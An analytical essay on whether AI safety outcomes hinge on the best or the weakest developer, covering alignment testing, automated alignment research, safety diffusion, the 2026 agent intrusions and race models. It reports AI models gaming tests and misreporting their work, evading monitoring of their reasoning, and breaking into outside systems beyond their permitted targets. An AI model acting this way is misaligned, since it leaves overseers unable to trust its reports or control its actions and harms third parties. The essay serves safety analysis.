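In July 1969, anyone with a television could see that Apollo had succeeded. Martin and Halina point out that everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded once the first test bomb exploded. But there is no agreed test that would show that a highly capable AI system is aligned.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain that developers cannot safely test how a system will act when it could cause serious harm. Developers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what this evidence implies about the real system, and experts may disagree without any way to settle the matter.

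Researchers in other sciences have made many bad judgements that were later corrected. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this kind of correction. If they wrongly conclude that a system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

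Tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them. Hubinger reports signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, and people may overlook details that reveal a test. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. When researchers working with Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

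Testing can miss serious problems even when a model does not know it is being tested. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot complete without going beyond the permitted targets. The audit may have tested the wrong things, so its failure does not establish that the models knew they were being tested.

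Adding more tests may not help much if a misaligned system can recognise them. Suppose such a system has a one in five chance of passing any one test. If five tests are independent, it passes all of them about once in 3,000 attempts. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that it can recognise every test and behave well throughout. It then passes all five about 5% of the time, more than 150 times as often, and further tests of the same type would hardly reduce that figure.

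The missing test affects the choice between one project and several, because the maximum rule assumes that people can identify the best attempt and use it. Suppose two projects each have an independent, even chance of producing a method that works. With a perfect test, a developer can pick a working method whenever there is one, so the chance of success is 0.75. If nobody can tell the methods apart, the developer has to choose at random and the chance is 0.5, the same as with one project. If every working method passes the test but half of the failed ones also pass, the chance is about 0.63.

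Without a good test for alignment, several attempts lose much of their value as insurance. But a second team can still look for the first team's mistakes, which matters more when no public event will reveal them. A single project that checks its own work may wrongly declare success. Developers could also layer methods instead of choosing between them, as long as the methods don't interfere.

Researchers are trying to build better tests. Hubinger recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign so that they know what a good test should find. He also recommends interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a model's thinking may be harder to disguise than its behaviour. If part of alignment resembles Apollo, that part may well include developing a reliable test. This work would probably require access to advanced models, and one success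 would be useful to every other project.

### The automated alignment researchers study

AI systems may soon do much of this research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten failures to work on one at a time, including deception, flattery of users, invented facts, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

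For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and shared the results on a forum. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one advanced chip. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on test questions, and other AI systems checked their code for violations.

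Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's original result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raises a model's result on a test from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the scores were combined with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

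According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

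Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct, because the human participants could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and some of those scores would have been high by luck. If luck gave each score a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about eight points better than it was. The human participants may not have been the strongest in the field, and researchers at leading companies would have more time and resources.

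For deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging evidence that each generation of AI could help align the next, although the test covered only the same ten failures.

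All this work had a measurable target, which alignment in general lacks. People chose the failures and the tests, and the agents then found ways to improve the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research whose quality is hard to judge, and that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. The study is mostly evidence about the easier levels of Olah's scale.

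Cheating may also be more common where honest success is harder. Monitoring detected cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. However, Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but alignment may include problems that AI agents cannot solve and whose answers people cannot check.

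### Would AI labour favour one project or many?

Cheap AI labour could make alignment research easier to divide. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of the chips. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, so a university group could repeat much of the work. Small teams that once had too few researchers to make progress might now be large enough.

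This holds only while the experiments are small. At half an hour each, 150 attempts use about 75 chip-hours of training, but a single experiment that needed 1,000 chips for a week would use 168,000. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when AI systems work on tasks for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. If so, computing power will be the limit on research, and the organisations with the most of it will be able to run both the most AI researchers and the largest experiments.

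Research can also depend on access to a company's models. An outside group could not have run the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's permission, and a company may use its strongest models internally before anyone else can buy access to them. AI labour could therefore raise the effort threshold for research on the most advanced systems while lowering it for other research.

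Dividing the work among more organisations may also bring less variety than it used to. Ten laboratories that employ different people have some chance of making different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if all ten use the same AI model, the shared weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), data and training could make their errors more correlated. The agents in the August study tended strongly to converge. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of methods.

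The study's design probably caused part of that convergence, since the agents read the same survey and could see one another's results. The convergence may even have been efficient, since the score in one test fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could no longer read the shared forum, though this was a single run. Researchers can also ask for more variety. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI system rated as sufficiently new, the agents found methods that scored at least as well on the main tests. In the simulated conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

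A project with enough computing power could run many different approaches. Ten projects using one company's model, however, might amount to only a few independent attempts. To be independent, projects would probably need AI researchers from different developers and people who could check the results without relying on the same models.

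## Which AI safety outcomes depend on the best project, and which on the worst?

After one project discovers an alignment method, someone still has to check that it works, tell other developers about it and get them to use it. Other tasks, such as preventing the theft of a dangerous model, would remain even if every developer had a perfect method. Success at some of these tasks depends on the best project, and at others on the worst.

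### Sorting the tasks

Blomquist and colleagues treat breakthroughs in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) as a single best effort problem. They treat shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort problem, and basic safety and monitoring in every country that builds or uses AI as a weakest link problem. The table sorts six narrower tasks the same way.

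| Task | Rule that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an alignment method | Maximum | One working method can serve everyone |
| Testing it | Maximum for inventing a test, minimum for applying it | Anyone can reuse a good test, but each developer has to run it |
| Publishing it | Maximum | One disclosure informs everyone |
| Adopting it in every dangerous system | Minimum | One unprotected system may be enough for a catastrophe |
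| Protecting model weights from theft | Minimum | A thief needs only one copy |
| Preparing society for misuse | Mostly the sum | Each defender reduces the damage a little |

Testing is the most mixed of the six. One team can invent a test that everyone can use, but the test does nothing for a system whose developer skips it. Having more testers also helps to find flaws. If ten testers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 89%.

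A model's weights are only as secure as the least careful organisation that holds a copy. If they are stolen, even good alignment work may not protect anyone from the thief, because the thief can undo it. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people with access to a language model's weights removed most of its safety features for a few hundred dollars, using consumer-grade computers.

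Preparing society for misuse includes fixing vulnerable software and improving the response to disease outbreaks. Each hospital that updates its computers reduces the number of possible victims, so the contributions roughly add up. But one programmer can write a fix that thousands of organisations install, and one neglected computer can let an attacker into a whole network. This work would matter even if every developer had solved alignment, because if the people in control want to cause harm, better alignment helps them do it. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem.

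When a safety outcome depends on the worst project, improving it is awkward for a funder, because it means helping the least careful developer. That developer may not want help, and the expertise it receives could make its products more competitive.

### From best effort to weakest link

Suppose that several developers can build systems capable of causing a catastrophe, and that they all depend on the best available alignment method. Let m be the quality of that method and let a₁, a₂, … aₙ be how fully each developer applies it, from 0 to 1. If the least safe system determines the outcome, then:

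Safety = m × min(a₁, a₂, … aₙ)

The quality m is the maximum across research projects, since it comes from the most successful one. Suppose the best method scores 9, and three developers apply it at 100%, 90% and 20%. Their systems score 9, 8.1 and 1.8, and the outcome for the world is the lowest score, 1.8. Improving the method from 9 to 10 raises the outcome only to 2, while moving the last developer from 20% to 40% raises it to 3.6.

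The minimum covers only systems capable of doing the damage in question. A careless company whose chatbot is too weak to cause a catastrophe is not a weak link, though it may become one as its models improve. The formula also assumes that a safer system cannot protect people from a less safe one. Whether that is true depends on how far ahead the leading developer is.

### How one project's method reaches another's system

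A safety method protects people from a rival's system only if its inventor discloses it, it works on the rival's system, and the rival can afford to use it. Even when each condition is likely to hold, the chance that they all hold can be low. Suppose the inventor has a 90% chance of disclosing the method. Each of four rivals then has a 90% chance of finding that it works and a separate 90% chance of finding it affordable. The chance that all four use it is 39%.

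Blomquist and colleagues think developers could share testing protocols, monitoring tools and procedures for handling incidents without making anyone's AI much more capable. They are less sure about technical alignment research and scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check). Very capable systems probably need these methods most, but companies and governments have more reason to keep them secret.

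A method that needs only samples of a model's answers should be fairly easy to transfer to a differently built system. But one that relies on a particular internal structure, or on the inventor's private data, may need a good deal of further research before it works elsewhere.

The third condition concerns the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe costs of this kind:

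- **Money and time.** A developer has to collect better data, run more tests and sometimes do new research.
- **Lost position.** A slower developer may lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce talent or hardware.
- **Lower performance.** A self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but takes longer to arrive.
- **Products not built.** A company may give up the revenue from a system that it considers too harmful.

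Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that benefit is large, a company loses little by delaying. Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI companies care only about profit, but they often assume it to study a bad case.

Under the minimum rule, the outcome depends on the largest tax the least willing developer will pay. For example, if five developers would accept extra costs of up to 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 30%, only two would adopt a method that adds 10% to costs, and four would adopt one that adds 4%. All five would adopt a method only if it adds 2% or less, or if a regulator makes refusal more expensive.

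Reducing the tax is closer to a single best effort problem. If one team works out how to apply a method at a quarter of the cost and publishes the result, the method becomes cheaper for everybody. So a well-funded safety project might do more good by making an adequate method cheap than by making an excellent one slightly better.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment technique to have spread between rivals. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly.

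| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the modern version, tested on simulated robots and video games |
| September 2019 | OpenAI researchers publish results from using it on a language model |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT, a family of models trained with it, the default for its paying developers |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its work on an assistant trained with it |
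| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with it |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 chat models trained with it |

The technique met all three conditions unusually well. Its inventors, who came from two rival organisations, published it openly. One inventor, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, so the knowledge also spread as people changed jobs. The method can work on almost any model whose outputs people can compare.

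The extra training also took little computing power. OpenAI reported that training its largest InstructGPT model from GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 itself. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The training did reduce scores on some standard tests, a loss that OpenAI called an alignment tax, but mixing in some of the original training material removed most of it. Anthropic found that performance fell only in small models.

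Even so, the technique took about five years to go from first publication to general use in commercial chatbots, partly because the language models had to improve first. Publication also did not guarantee adoption. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile conversations in February 2023. Guest and colleagues write that Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques, RLHF in particular, to make it less blatantly misaligned. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's main partner, so a lack of access is an unlikely explanation.

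RLHF is a favourable example because it made products better. A method without that advantage would probably spread more slowly, and developers might have much less than five years to adopt it.

### Mistaken success

Guest and colleagues describe a robot from early work on learning from human feedback that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A developer could make the same kind of mistake about a far more dangerous system.

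Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of building an unsafe system, wrongly believing it safe and deploying it. If the projects are independent, all five avoid this mistake with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. So:

Chance that at least one makes the mistake = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

| Chance for each project | 2 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
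| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

To bring the combined risk from five projects down to 10%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 2%.

The chance of a discovery rises in the same way. If each of the five projects has a 30% chance of finding a working method, the chance that at least one finds it is 83%. Extra projects therefore make both discovery and mistaken deployment more likely. The discovery prevents the mistake only if the project about to make it learns of the better method and uses it.

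Independence matters here too, but its effect is different. Suppose all five projects have a 5% chance of relying on the same faulty test, and separate mistakes bring each project's total risk of deploying an unsafe system to 10%. Compared with five independent 10% risks, the chance that at least one project deploys an unsafe system falls from 41% to about 28%, but the chance that all five do rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. Shared errors therefore make the outlook somewhat better if one unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe, but much worse if the world could survive one failure with the help of the other four systems.

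### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a more general version of this problem. Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. They estimate its value independently, with some error. If the action is harmful, one agent with an overly optimistic estimate is enough to make it happen. The agent who acts is the one with the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

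One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical model, each agent's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. None of the agents in the model is selfish or reckless, but real AI developers may also gain money or influence from deploying a system, which should make the problem worse.

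Agents can compensate by demanding stronger evidence when others could also act. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with several rivals should require stronger evidence of safety than a lone developer, even though competition gives it a reason to require less.

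As a general remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents should reduce their willingness to act alone, for example by sharing their evidence and reasoning first. However, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Apollo is a useful example for the critics, since NASA might have missed its deadline if John Houbolt had gone along with the agency's preference for direct ascent. But Houbolt had to persuade NASA to choose his flight plan, whereas a developer can release a dangerous system without persuading anyone.

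The unilateralist's curse also applies to publication. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of one magazine worked out the mechanism and published it. If a safety method also makes AI more capable, any group that knows it can release it to everyone, even when publishing it is a bad idea.

Some mistaken deployments are also reversible. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep control of the weights and give customers access through the developers' own servers, so that they can restrict or withdraw a model if problems appear. If this caught half of all mistakes in time, the combined risk in the five-project example would fall from 41% to 23%. Withdrawing a model would not help if it did its damage quickly or before release.

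### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from four leading developers entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The main cases happened during tests of how well the models could hack.

| Made public | Developer | What its models did | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | Irregular |
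| 4 August | Anthropic | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute |
| By 7 August | OpenAI | Entered a real website with the same name as a fictional target | Irregular |
| By 7 August | Meta | Entered an outside organisation's system | Irregular |
| 18 September | Google | Entered the systems of three companies | Irregular |

Irregular, which tests AI models for developers, is an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Few companies do this kind of testing, so rival developers often use the same one. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced breaches from its tests of four developers' models to a single issue. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet, although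 the models' instructions described a simulation.

These four failures are therefore not independent. They resemble the shared faulty test in the five-project example, and they are at least as much evidence about one contractor's set-up as about the developers' models. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, acknowledged the error but said the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

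The models' behaviour is some evidence that no developer's alignment training reliably prevented this. This evidence is limited because the testers had told the models to attack a target. Anthropic also says, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that its models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as the same failure, because the models broke out of OpenAI's own isolated environment instead of finding a connection that a contractor had left open. In the UK institute's case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. So the six entries in the table have roughly three separate causes.

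The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence that good practice at one developer does not prevent failures at others. However careful Anthropic, Google and Meta had been, their precautions could not have stopped OpenAI's agents. The Irregular cases are less informative on this point because all four developers had the same weakness, so there was no careful developer to compare them with. They do show that a developer's safety can depend on a supplier it does not control.

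The known cases may be a small part of the total. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. After further disclosures in September, including an intrusion into an Australian government website, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause protected people from whatever those training runs might have done, but not from other companies' training runs.

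OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found its first three incidents. The rate was about one in 47,000 runs, though it was presumably much higher in the faulty environment alone. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for longer.

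The information spread slowly, though. Irregular told the developers in late July, but seven weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and Google's. Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that Irregular declined in early August to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular has since fixed the fault, and one repair was enough for all the customers who used that test, but other testing companies still have to check their own tests.

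## Does the leading AI developer settle the outcome for everyone?

If one developer gets far enough ahead, the others' carelessness may stop mattering. The leader's systems might prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI, or they might cause a catastrophe themselves. In either case, the outcome would depend on a single project, though not necessarily the one that is best at safety.

### Decisive strategic advantage

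In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to dominate the world. The usual argument that an AI developer could gain one starts with AI that can do AI research. The leading developer uses its best model to build a better one, which helps to build the next. A rival a few months behind has weaker models doing its research, so it improves more slowly and falls further behind. Eventually the leader's systems are so much more capable that nobody can resist them.

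If those systems are misaligned, no other developer's precautions can help. In the favourable version, the leader has aligned its systems, and they defend everyone against unsafe systems that other developers build later. The argument depends on these premises:

- **Growth.** AI research by AI systems turns a lead of a few months into a very large gap in ability.
- **No catching up.** Rivals cannot close the gap by copying, stealing or buying the leader's technology.
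- **Control.** The leader can turn greater ability into power over others before rivals or governments respond.
- **Protection.** The leader's systems can defend people against unsafe ones, and the leader uses them for that. Only the favourable version needs this premise.

### Can a short lead become a large one?

A lead can stay the same length in months while becoming much more important. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, so a four-month lead equals about 5 points.

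Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times as fast for any developer that reaches a certain level, and that the runner-up reaches it four months after the leader. By then the leader is 50 points ahead, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and the record holder of early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If automated research only doubles the speed, the leader is 10 points ahead, which is close to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A 10-point lead would be valuable but hardly decisive.

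The growth premise needs a large speed-up, and the public evidence for one is thin. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record and above what the recent trend predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but they treat this score as only one data point. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That rating describes the model's capabilities and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

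Epoch has also tested whether AI can do the work of Epoch's staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports and interactive data tools. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments or interpreting results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer models still didn't meet the standard Epoch expects of employees.

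If AI developers' research has the same bottleneck, that limits how much automation can speed it up. When people still have to do the work that takes up half of a project's time, fully automating the other half can at most double the project's speed. However, Epoch's tasks differ from training a frontier model, and developers may have stronger models in-house.

### How long do leads last?

GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch's index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus then became the first of 17 models to take the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They typically kept it for much less time, with a median of about seven weeks. These are the longest leads:

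| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |

The median understates how long developers led, because a company's new model can replace its own older one at the top. When o1 replaced o1-mini, OpenAI kept the lead, which it held for 194 days across the two models. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. The index mostly covers models that people outside the company can use, so it would miss a developer that was far ahead in private.

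The race was still close in the autumn of 2026. In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Who led also depended on the skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, a skill that may matter more for automating AI research.

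Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a 5-point lead on Epoch's index, worth about four months at the usual rate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model ranked second on a separate index, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index. These figures imply that OpenAI cut the gap from 8 points to 3 in about a week. The gap between released models can therefore be a poor guide to the real lead, since the runner-up may have its next model nearly ready.

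Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates:

| Date of estimate | What Epoch compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The last estimate covers only one skill, so the table doesn't show that the overall gap is growing. The conversion into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points, but gaining 8 points would take more than six months at the usual rate of progress.

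If these lags persist, rivals will probably keep catching up, and the leader would have to turn its advantage into control within months. A country's lead could last longer than a company's. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an American leader's closest rivals are likely to be other American companies, under the same government.

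### Could the leader protect everyone else?

Even a developer with by far the best model needs chips, electricity and a government that lets it operate. Its government could take over the project, and other governments could threaten it. People who accept the control premise reply that a sufficiently capable system could get around these obstacles through hacking, persuasion or new weapons. Nobody can test this claim in advance, and it is probably the most speculative part of the argument.

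Protection is a little easier to study, because AI systems already help defend computers. OpenAI has limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A protective leader would find and fix weaknesses like these before less careful developers' models could exploit them.

But publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. In offline tests, Epoch researchers gave an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome. Even if the leading developer finds flaws months before others do, people can remain exposed until they install the fixes.

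The leader could protect people more thoroughly by stopping others from building dangerous systems. That would require much more control over companies and countries, which the leader could easily misuse. The leader would also need AI systems it could trust with that power. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two leading models in November 2026, was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. According to thezvi, it was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

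### The race to be first

If the first project does settle the outcome, every developer has a strong reason to be first, and may take risks to get there. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams, using these variables:

- **Capability (c):** each team's skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
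- **Safety (s):** the level of precaution each team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Importance of capability (µ):** when µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- **Enmity (e):** how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

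Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

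s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and what matters is its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its gamble would then be worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to gamble as long as s is no higher than:

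s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader can thus be as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. The values in the table come from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
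|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

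Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners on safety. But knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, and µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when each team knows both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

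"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described the real situation as close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, so they are probably closer to the paper's case with the most information, though they still have to guess what their rivals have in-house.

### What the race model leaves out

The model assumes that only the winner's safety matters, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. It shows what may happen if the developers believe the assumption.

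Safety is also only a disadvantage to developers in the model. Real developers benefit when alignment makes their products more useful, and research can reduce the alignment tax. Both would make the race safer than it is in the model. The model also has no regulator and no chance for a team to learn from a small accident and become more careful.

Other omissions probably make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their systems are, whereas a real team may mistakenly believe its system is safe. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They acknowledge that one could refine the model with vaguer information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, or a race that unfolds over time.

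### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead but needs six more months of safety work before it releases its next system. It can finish the work and lose first place, cut the work short, or persuade its rival to wait.

Suppose a new system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe without the extra work, and each month of work reduces this by four percentage points. The rival plans no extra work unless there is an agreement. The table compares a world where the first system determines the outcome with one where either system could cause the catastrophe, independently of the other.

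| The leader's choice | Risk if the first system decides everything | Risk if either system can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the work and fall behind | 30% | 34% |
| Cut the work to four months | 14% | 40% |
| Agree that both will do six months' work | 6% | 12% |

An agreement is best in both cases, but the ranking of the other two choices changes. If the first system decides everything, the leader should work on safety until its rival is about to catch up, and then release. If either system can do the damage, staying first does nothing for safety, so the leader should finish the safety work. A developer that cuts safety work to stay ahead, and says this makes the world safer, is therefore assuming that the leader settles the outcome and that its rival would be less careful. The rival may think the developer is the less careful one.

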